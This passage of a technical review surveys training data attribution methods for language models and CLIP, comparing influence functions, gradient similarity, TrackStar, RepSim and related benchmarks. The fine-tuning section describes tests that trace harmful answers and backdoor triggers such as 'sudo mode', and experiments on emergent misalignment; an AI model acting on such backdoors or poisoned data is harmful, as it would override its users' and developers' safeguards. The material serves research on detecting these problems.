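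The one-step test favours gradient methods, however, because it measures something close to the gradient product that TrackStar computes. It also starts from the finished model, so another step on a sentence that taught the model a fact long ago may change little. The test therefore shows which passages would affect the finished model most, and these may not be the passages that taught it the fact. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue more generally that the effects of removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mix are separate questions, and that an estimate for one does not answer the others.

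Many of the other passages TrackStar retrieved were still relevant. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the entities' names. For a query about a man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which would help a model predict Dutch. Other retrieved passages look like errors. For a query about the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and films.

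The share of fact-stating passages fell for the most common facts, which appear at least 10,000 times. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may learn these facts early in training, so their gradients are small by the end. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that timing matters. It estimates how far a step on each example moves a model towards its final parameters, in 18 training runs of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Literature was more influential early in training, and science and technology later. Methods that use only the final checkpoint, such as TrackStar, could therefore miss the early sources. But the estimates were least reliable early in training. On the smallest model, their correlation with exact values was 0.62 near the start and 0.95 late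 in training.

TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 to 0.001 when the search grew from 300 candidate sentences per query to all 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues mainly blame TRAK's classifier-style output function and its failure to normalise gradient lengths. For plain gradient similarity, normalising raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266, and adding a curvature correction estimated from the training text raised it only to 0.290. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the curvature correction accounted for most of TRAK's success, although that test measured agreement with retraining.

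### Facts and reasoning in larger models

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared the sources of answers to factual questions and simple mathematics questions. The researchers applied EK-FAC influence functions to two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they scored 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as the slope of a line between two points. They looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents.

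| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues think the larger model's rate was lower on factual questions because it was asked more obscure ones, such as what year a particular library opened.

For reasoning questions, the influential documents tended to show a method. A document that influenced one slope question usually had a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and all 20 on the larger one. Control questions with similar wording but no reasoning mostly lacked this pattern, so shared wording probably doesn't explain it. The formatting of the steps explained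 some of it. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures for these tasks and were not retrieving stored answers.

The main objection, which the researchers raise themselves, is that they scored only about 2.5 billion tokens, so the models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents ranked outside the top 500. Sampling could also have lowered the rates for facts, because a document can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample.

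The retraining check covered fine-tuning, not pretraining. Removing the fine-tuning documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing the same number chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the method, but it doesn't show that the documents about slopes taught the models to calculate slopes.

### Training with and without the evidence

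Sindlinger and colleagues tested the link between influence and learning more directly by controlling what their models saw. Their test has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences. Keep only the questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
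3. Score the training sentences for these questions and count how many of the top ten contain the property. This share is the precision.

The models used the GPT-2 design with 125 million or 356 million parameters, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed documents. The experiments on facts also used a model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The study compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, the version of EK-FAC without corrected eigenvalues.

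The grammar questions each paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model had to give the correct one a higher probability:

- **Existential "there":** "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Reflexives:** "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- **Negative polarity:** "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- **Question structure:** "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

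Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts that relate two entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, if both entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more, since deleting every mention of France, for example, would change the whole corpus.

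| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Highest precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Negative polarity | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Question structure | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

*Results for the models trained on the most text. Guessing gives 50% on grammar and almost 0% on facts.*

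The low figures for facts are still far better than chance. The sentences removed for all the facts made up 0.6% of the Common Corpus training set and 1.2% of Wikipedia, so the sentences for any one fact were a tiny share. But a perfect score was possible, because each fact had at least ten sentences naming both entities.

K-FAC had the highest precision on all four kinds of grammar, and TrackStar had the highest on facts. Gradient similarity was usually the worst, although it beat TrackStar on question structure by 37% to 15%. Correcting for curvature, which helps with image classifiers, therefore mostly helped in this test too.

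These precision figures also depend on having an incorrect sentence for comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Someone investigating a model's output often has no such pair. Using the correct sentence alone made little difference to precision for existential "there", question structure and facts, but lowered it much more for reflexives and negative polarity.

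BM25 achieved 100% on reflexives, but this was easy because the researchers had defined the property by removing sentences containing words such as "himself", without checking the grammar. The two sentences in the pair about the boy differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves a search for "himself", and every sentence it finds counts as correct. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. For the pair "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", it leaves a search for "France" that doesn't favour sentences that also mention Paris. Apart from reflexives, BM25 equalled the best influence method only on question structure and did worse on the rest.

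### Why attribution recovered so few facts

Removing the fact-bearing sentences lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points because gains offset many of the losses. The Common Corpus model had learned 113 facts, and its filtered version lost 52 of them but gained 30 others. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 of 659 facts and gained 158. Sindlinger and colleagues think some gains came from removing competing answers. For example, a model that has seen little about Warsaw may be less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. With 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus instead of 5.6 billion, accuracy dropped by 9.1 points.

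One explanation for the low precision is that the influence methods miss the source. The methods differ on the same questions, so at least some of their rankings are poor. There is also an artefact in the results for the Wikipedia model, where 22% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to length normalisation, which increases the weight of a single name in a very short text.

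Scoring whole documents can also hide a source. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores had mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common words and a few unusual tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues separated these and penalised the relevant tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

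The other explanation is that a model builds its knowledge of a fact from a lot of indirect evidence. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of sentences named only one of the fact's entities and 19% named both. Single mentions are far more common, and they can teach a model which answers are likely. The filtered Common Corpus model also kept 61 of the 113 facts. This doesn't prove indirect learning, because the filter may have missed some variants of the names and deliberately left single mentions of the most common entities. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite Christoph and colleagues (2025), who could find no sentence naming both entities for some of the facts that models could recall.

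Both explanations could be partly right. The precision figures cover only facts that the model lost when the sentences were removed, which suggests that those sentences were necessary. A group of sentences can be necessary even if other sentences have more influence individually. Some of the losses may also be due to chance. The full and filtered models started from the same parameters but were trained on their data in different orders, and the 30 gains show that answers can change without added direct evidence. If the model lost a fact by chance, ranking other text higher does not count against an attribution method.

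More training runs would help separate these effects, but Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) illustrates the problem on a small network. The correlation between predicted and measured leave-one-out effects was close to zero because the outputs varied so much between runs. Averaging over very many runs revealed small differences that the method had predicted correctly.

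Another limit of the test is that all the models used the GPT-2 design, so it cannot show how architecture affects the results. The researchers scored only a sample of 5 million sentences, plus all the relevant sentences for the factual tests, so they may have missed influential text elsewhere. Their grammar filters also made errors. In a sample checked by hand, only 62% of the sentences marked for question structure had it, and the filter found only 62% of the sentences that did.

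Precision also changed with the definition of learning. Longer sentences usually have lower total probabilities, so Sindlinger and colleagues tried adjusting for length when deciding which questions to keep. With the adjustment, K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46% on reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% on negative polarity. The drop means little because only eight negative polarity questions remained.

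### Removing indirect evidence

Removing the supposedly indirect evidence and retraining is a direct way to choose between the explanations. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five transformers, each with 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and used EK-FAC to rank the sentences by influence for each phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the phenomenon itself, about 2.5% of the corpus.

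Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less, so shared words cannot explain the effect.

The effect was also specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, whereas removing another phenomenon's indirect evidence lowered it by 0.3. One influential sentence for a rule about reflexives in complicated clauses was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a reflexive but no complicated clause, so a strict filter doesn't count it as an example of the rule.

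This is strong evidence that influence functions can find text that matters without containing the target property. In the tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, sentences containing the phenomenon being tested made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and under 19% for 14 of the 15 phenomena. Some of the other sentences, which appear to be mistakes, may therefore be correct results.

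Dai and colleagues also found that removing the indirect evidence did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the phenomenon. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more in general, because they chose the indirect sentences for their high influence but the direct ones at random, and could compare the two for only five phenomena. The filters, which they did not check by hand, may also have missed some direct examples. The damage was generally greatest on phenomena the models had barely learned, where removing text may disturb a weak preference for the wording of the test sentences.

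The experiment tests the ranking on large groups of sentences, so it doesn't show that the ten highest sentences are the right ones or that the scores predict the size of the loss. It also required 270 trained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though the models were tiny by current standards. A similar experiment on facts would show whether the single mentions of a fact that K-FAC ranks highly help a model recall that fact.

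### Duplicates and undisclosed corpora

Repeated text complicates all of these tests. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Summing their scores then counts the same contribution twice, and a list of the top ten sources may contain ten versions of one sentence. Leave-one-out retraining can instead give both copies almost no credit.

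Duplicates are common even in corpora considered clean. Common Corpus's creators had reported very few, but when Sindlinger and colleagues removed exact repeats from their sample, only 47.7% of the sentences remained. Paraphrases are harder to find. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that pretraining data still contains near-duplicates, reworded templates and overlapping web pages even after aggressive deduplication. If a filter misses a few paraphrases of a fact, a model trained on the filtered data can still learn it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the sentences they removed were unimportant.

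The remaining copy may be in another language. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English factual questions in documents in languages such as Spanish or Portuguese. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes experiments that remove facts from Persian training text to test whether a model can transfer them from English. A control removes sentences at random but keeps every sentence naming a relevant entity, to separate the effect of losing a fact from the effect of having less text.

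If a developer keeps its corpus secret, outsiders can't split the data, count the copies or check whether a better source exists. Ruis and colleagues had access to Cohere's data and published their questions and some of the documents, but other researchers can't repeat the full search because the corpus is proprietary.

*DataDignity* (2026) avoids this problem by inventing the facts. It continues pretraining a model on made-up encyclopedia articles, asks the model about them, and tests whether attribution finds the right article. The original corpus can remain secret because it shouldn't contain the invented facts. But the model learns these facts at the end of training, from a small, known set of documents. A method that succeeds on this test could still fail on a real fact that the model learned much earlier in training, from thousands of partial mentions.

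## Fine-tuned language models: a negative result and the replies to it

Fine-tuning is easier to study than pretraining, because the training set is small and researchers can decide what goes into it. It has also produced the bluntest negative result on attribution. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, and concluded that they perform poorly in most settings. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared a ResNet with a vision transformer.)

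### What LoRA trains

Li and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), as most researchers in this area do. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 4, B is 4,096 by 4 and A is 4 by 4,096, so training adjusts 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Li and colleagues added rank-4 matrices of this kind to two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, which gives Llama 2 about 2 million trainable parameters. They computed influence using only these parameters. Grosse and colleagues had used only the MLP layers, so the two studies examined different parts of the transformer.

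### The tests and scores

Each test checked whether the training example that a method ranked highest belonged to the same category as the query.

For the first test, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with harmless ones. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on such a mixture raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.24% to about 90%. The methods then had to trace a harmful answer to the harmful examples. The second test used ten types of arithmetic problem, ten ways of transforming a sentence, and sentences expressing five emotions. The third used backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests.

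Li and colleagues compared three gradient methods (gradient similarity, LiSSA and DataInf) with RepSim, which uses no gradients and compares the model's internal activations at the last token of each text.

| Test | Random guessing | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 25% of the data | 25 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
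| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 20 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Sentence transformations | 10 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |

*Percentage of queries for which the top-ranked example was in the right category, on Llama 2*

In the backdoor tests, the gradient methods were right 72% to 73% of the time with one trigger phrase and 26% to 43% with five, while RepSim was right 100% of the time in both cases. Results on Mistral were broadly similar. But RepSim did less well further down its rankings. When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, only 16% of its 20 top-ranked examples on Mistral were harmful.

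Category tests are a substitute for retraining, and how well they work depends on the task. They work well for harmful examples, because fine-tuning on harmless data alone left Llama 2 almost as safe as before. They work less well for emotions, where a joyful sentence might help a model recognise anger, just as photographs of dogs helped Koh and Liang's classifier recognise a fish. Category tests also favour RepSim, which selects texts of the same kind. Li and colleagues also retrained on the examples each method selected. RepSim's selections produced better models for emotions and sentence transformations, but all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

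### Is curvature error to blame?

Li and colleagues propose three causes, the first of which is errors in inverting the Hessian. They argue that the Hessian of a LoRA-tuned model has low rank, so most directions are flat. Adding a damping constant λ then makes the inverse close to I/λ, which weights every direction equally and turns an influence function into gradient similarity. Consistent with this, LiSSA and gradient similarity got almost the same scores.

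The argument has a gap, because the approximation holds only in directions where the curvature is much smaller than λ. Suppose 1,000 directions out of a million have a curvature of 10 and the rest are flat, so the average curvature is 0.01. Li and colleagues report using the same damping λ as Grosse and colleagues, who set it to a tenth of the average curvature, or 0.001 here. The formula then divides by about 10 in the curved directions and by 0.001 in the flat ones. The flat directions matter little for the scores, because common approximations compute the curvature from the training gradients, which therefore lie in the curved directions.

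A simpler explanation for LiSSA's scores is that Li and colleagues ran it for only ten iterations, when an accurate estimate often needs thousands. In LiSSA's standard form, ten iterations multiply a direction with a damped curvature of 0.1 by 6.9 and one with a damped curvature of 0.001 by 10.9. The exact inverse would multiply them by 10 and 1,000 respectively. The two directions therefore get similar weights, when the second should get 100 times as much as the first.

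DataInf has a different limitation. It replaces the inverse of the average curvature with an average of inverses, one per training example, each of which has a simple closed form. *DataInf* (2023) presents this as well suited to LoRA. But each example's inverse differs from I/λ in only one direction. After averaging, the fractions by which DataInf reduces the weights of a layer's directions add up to less than 1, so it cannot halve the weights of even two directions at once. The exact inverse in the example above reduces the weights of a thousand directions by a factor of 10,000.

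The tests are therefore weak evidence against influence functions with accurate curvature. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC.

### Convergence and changes in behaviour

The second proposed cause is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged. Li and colleagues computed scores at checkpoints throughout training. RepSim stayed accurate, while DataInf and gradient similarity fluctuated together. But Bae and colleagues had found that non-convergence also caused large errors on small networks, so the problem is not specific to language models. SOURCE and AdamW-influence don't require convergence.

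Shrinking gradients may also have contributed to the poor results. Li and colleagues trained on the harmful mixtures for up to 50 passes. Once a model has learned an example well, that example's gradient is small, and a harmless example that the model still fits badly can outrank it for almost any query. This could explain why gradient similarity was right only 0.1% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. In one case, both LiSSA and gradient similarity traced instructions for insider trading to an explanation of linear regression.

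The third cause, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters need not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and fine-tuning it on harmful data both moved its parameters a distance of 0.13, but only the model trained on harmful data became unsafe.

An influence score is the shift in parameters multiplied by the query's gradient, not this distance, so two shifts of the same length can have very different scores. If the gradient is (1, 0), then to first order a shift of (0.13, 0) changes the loss by 0.13, while a shift of (0, 0.13) leaves it unchanged.

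Results from more accurate methods also show that the definition can work on fine-tuned language models. Ilyas and Engstrom obtained a near-perfect LDS with MAGIC on a LoRA-tuned Gemma-2B, and AdamW-influence did fairly well on Llama at a low learning rate. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library, used 400 retrained models and reports LDS values for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC on GPT-2 that are comparable to the original ones.

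*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports an LDS of about 0.995 for MAGIC on small GPT-2-style models fine-tuned on 2,048 children's stories. It introduces SPELL, which reduces computation by sharing a limited number of passes back through training among many queries. With 50 passes and 1% of the data removed, SPELL reached 39% of MAGIC's score on the stories and 37% on CIFAR-10 images, so it lost about as much accuracy relative to MAGIC on text as on images.

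Li and colleagues are still right that predicting a loss is not the same as predicting behaviour. A score for one harmful answer doesn't show how often the model will give harmful answers.

### Evidence in a few tokens

RepSim loses its advantage when the query concerns a particular fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes tests on Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned with LoRA on invented facts, such as the constant value that a made-up function returns. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. RepSim was weak throughout, while BM25 did well because the invented names were distinctive. On the function test, EK-FAC recovered 70% of the correct documents when each fact had one document and 45% when each had 50. TRAK fell from about 90% to below 10% over the same range.

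Part of the problem was the loss. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to a token, and the same factor appears in TRAK's formula. This factor shrinks the gradient of a well-learned token, even if that token states the fact. Averaging over a whole document then obscures the few useful tokens among many irrelevant ones. In one setting, gradient similarity recovered 1% of the correct documents. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, dropping the factor alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

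Dropping the factor also improved results by up to 4.9 times in a retraining test on real facts. On CIFAR-10, however, Park and colleagues found that dropping it from TRAK lowered the LDS. A setting that helps on an image classifier can evidently hurt on a language model, although the tests also differed in task and measurement.

### Three practical tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on three tasks. No method was best on all three.

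For the first task, choosing training data, Jiao and colleagues took a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model and trained it on about 100,000 further examples chosen by each method. When they started from the later of two checkpoints, average accuracy on seven tests was 49.8% with random examples, 50.3% with either BM25 or normalised gradient similarity, and 50.6% with a classifier that rates how educational a text is. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier took 1.07 times as much. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both gradient methods did slightly worse than the average random selection on all three target tests. Random selections differed by up to 1.5 points, so many of these gaps may be due to chance.

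The second task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added safe refusals of harmful requests. The third task was to find text that supports a fact. Jiao and colleagues changed names in the supporting text, for example from Microsoft to Google, so that methods could not rely on shared words.

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals added | Supporting facts |
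|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |
| BM25 | – | – | 0.236 |
| RepSim | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
| Gradient similarity, normalised | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |

*Results for Llama-3.2-1B. The first two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The last gives the share of supporting examples in the top 50. LESS normalises gradients and adjusts them for Adam.*

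Normalising the gradients helped more than correcting for curvature. This fits the earlier suggestion about Li and colleagues' results. None of their gradient methods normalised the gradients, so examples with large gradients could dominate.

Adding refusals hurt every attribution method but barely affected WildGuard. The methods often flagged the refusals as unsafe, apparently because they resemble unsafe conversations in style. This is an error, since training on refusals should make an unsafe answer less likely. The rankings still had some practical value, because removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining made the model safer.

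The gradient methods beat BM25 and RepSim on facts with Pythia, one of the 1-billion-parameter models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RepSim found 62.5% of the supporting examples and normalised gradient similarity found 62.6%. Jiao and colleagues could not scale EK-FAC or DataInf to the Llama model.

### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

A model's answer contains many words unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that responded to a question about revenge with violent advice, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. A standard influence function uses the loss on the whole response, so it ranks highly any training text that makes any of these words more likely. Its top results in this example were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

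Kowal and colleagues instead choose a direction v in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, such as "evil". If a(q) is the activity at one layer for a query q, the score for training example z is, apart from its sign,

∇(v · a(q)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Only the query's gradient has changed, and it now measures what would make the model represent the concept more strongly, whatever words the answer contains. For the revenge question, the top results were about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

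Kowal and colleagues tested whether these examples mattered using emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned, then removed examples according to their scores and retrained. On all four datasets, removing examples by their Concept Influence scores changed the model's "evil" score, as rated by another language model, more predictably than using standard influence functions. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score near 1%, while training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high.

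The reported speed-up of more than 20 times comes from Vector Filter, a simplified version of Concept Influence that discards the gradients and measures how strongly each training example activates v. For 1,000 training examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and standard influence functions took 1,161, excluding the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. Projection Difference, which also subtracts the activation produced by the answer the model would have given anyway, took 142 seconds.

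These shortcuts work best when the training data resembles the behaviour of interest. On a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems, Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Wrong answers don't resemble evil behaviour, but training on many of them can change how a model behaves on other tasks. Gradients can capture this effect because they estimate how an example changes the parameters.

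But Vector Filter did best on real conversations from the OpenAssistant project. A model fine-tuned on the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest matched the instruction-following score of one fine-tuned on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

That success may not extend to other behaviours. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove broad behaviours by filtering a varied fine-tuning dataset. The researchers ranked documents using a language model as a judge, as well as probes and other methods based on internal activity. Removing the highest-ranked documents often worked worse than removing documents at random. A broad behaviour may have so many sources that removing a small share of them has little effect.

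### When the answer comes from pretraining

A fine-tuned model may answer a question using something it learned in pretraining, in which case no fine-tuning example is the source of the answer. An ordinary influence function could score pretraining documents on the final model, but it would treat them as if they had been part of the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning replaced the output layer, this method cannot work because the pretraining loss can no longer be computed on the final model.

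Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, connect the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters θₚ. Specifically, they assume it minimises the fine-tuning loss plus

(α/2) ‖θ − θₚ‖².

Removing a pretraining document z first shifts θₚ by an amount proportional to Hₚ⁻¹ ∇L(z), where Hₚ is the pretraining curvature. The penalty then pulls the fine-tuned parameters the same way, but the fine-tuning data resists. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature σ, a fraction α/(σ + α) of the shift survives. If α is 0.0001, all of the shift survives in a flat direction, half where σ is also 0.0001, and only 1% where σ is about 0.01. Leaving out the constant factor α, the score is

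∇L(q) · (H_f + αI)⁻¹ Hₚ⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H_f is the fine-tuning curvature. Bao and colleagues take the query's gradient from the fine-tuned model and the document's gradient from the pretrained one. They use EK-FAC for both inverses.

The developers of real models did not train with this penalty. To defend the penalty, Bao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved the parameters of two existing models, and found a distance of at most 8% of the length of the original parameter vector.

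They tested the method on BLOOMZ-560m by searching for sentences that state a fact. With little damping, it did better than BM25, RepSim, gradient similarity and a single-stage influence function. With more damping, the gradient methods differed little. Their results on a very small transformer also suggest that the correction for curvature matters. EK-FAC's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with a slow iterative solution taken as the correct answer, compared with 0.22 for gradient similarity.

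None of this establishes that the documents caused the answers. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the fine-tuned model dolly-v2-3b wrongly answered China. According to the top-ranked Wikipedia article, they are not a Chinese tradition, and the article described a similar biscuit made in Kyoto. The article is relevant, but Bao and colleagues had already limited the search to texts similar in meaning to the query. It also contradicts the answer it supposedly influenced. SOURCE also handles several training stages, but its code was unavailable when Bao and colleagues ran their tests.

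### How far the methods agree

Without ground truth, a user might run several methods and trust the results they agree on. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested how often 12 methods agree, using five datasets and seven LoRA-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, internal activity, separate text-embedding models and shared words.

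The researchers first measured how well two methods' rankings of the training examples correlated. They then checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only the word-based and embedding methods predicted each other's rankings with more than 65% accuracy. Rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated. These patterns changed little from one model to another, though all the models were transformers.

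How influence functions ordered a pair of examples could be predicted well from gradient similarity, and vice versa, even though the two methods' rankings had almost no correlation on average. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about individual pairs without agreement about the whole ranking. But for a single query, 75% accuracy on pairs corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5, because their predictor can learn to reverse the order. An average near zero therefore suggests that the methods agree on some queries and give nearly opposite rankings on others. Anyone substituting gradient similarity for an influence function would need to know which queries have reversed rankings, since a reversed ranking presents the most harmful examples as the most helpful.

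## CLIP and losses that couple training examples

Influence functions assume that the training loss is a sum with one term per example. The losses for image classifiers and language models usually have this form, but the loss for CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) does not. CLIP trains a model to match images with captions. Developers use the trained model to classify images into categories named in words and to encode prompts for image generators.

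### How the loss links training pairs

A CLIP model has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The more similar the two embeddings, the better the match. In training, the model compares every image in a batch with every caption in it. Let Sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, divided by a number called the temperature, which training also adjusts. In a batch of three pairs, the loss of pair i is

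Lᵢ = −log [exp(Sᵢᵢ) / (exp(Sᵢ₁) + exp(Sᵢ₂) + exp(Sᵢ₃))] − log [exp(Sᵢᵢ) / (exp(S₁ᵢ) + exp(S₂ᵢ) + exp(S₃ᵢ))].

The first term is the loss for choosing the right caption for image i, and the second is the loss for choosing the right image for caption i. The other pairs in the batch supply the wrong answers, called negatives. Losses that compare a correct match with negatives are called contrastive.

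Suppose the pairs show a dog in snow (A), a wolf in snow (B) and a red bus (C), with these similarities:

| | Caption A | Caption B | Caption C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Image B | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Image C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Removing B changes the loss of both other pairs, even though the model's parameters stay the same.

| Pair | Loss with all three pairs | Loss without B |
|---|---|---|
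| A | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | – |
| C | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.59 | 0.19 |

Removing B lowers the total loss by 1.39. Half of that drop is B's own term, and the other half comes from A and C, which are easier to match without the wolf in the batch. An influence function that down-weights only B's own term misses the second half. This could matter because the model learns fine distinctions from similar negatives. With B in the batch, the model gives the wolf caption a 26% chance of belonging to the dog photograph, and training pushes the two apart.

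The total loss is still a sum over batches, so a standard influence function could score a whole batch. But people usually want to know the influence of a single image-text pair, and training normally reshuffles the batches every epoch.

### TRAK's CLIP experiment

Park and colleagues adapted TRAK to CLIP by treating the loss as two classification problems. If p₁ is the probability of matching an image to its caption and p₂ is the probability of matching the caption to its image, the output they attribute is

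f = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

For CLIP, TRAK uses a different output function in place of the single log-odds it uses for a classifier. The function's value for an image-caption pair depends on the other pairs in the batch, so TRAK needs a standard set of pairs for comparison. In an example batch of three pairs, the value for pair A is 1.75 when all three are present and 6 when pair B is removed.

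The current TRAK software, which may differ from the code behind the 2023 results, simulates a batch by comparing each pair with 300 embeddings chosen at random from a sample computed in advance. It treats those embeddings as constants when it computes the gradient, so the score includes a pair's own matching problem but not its effect as a negative example for other pairs.

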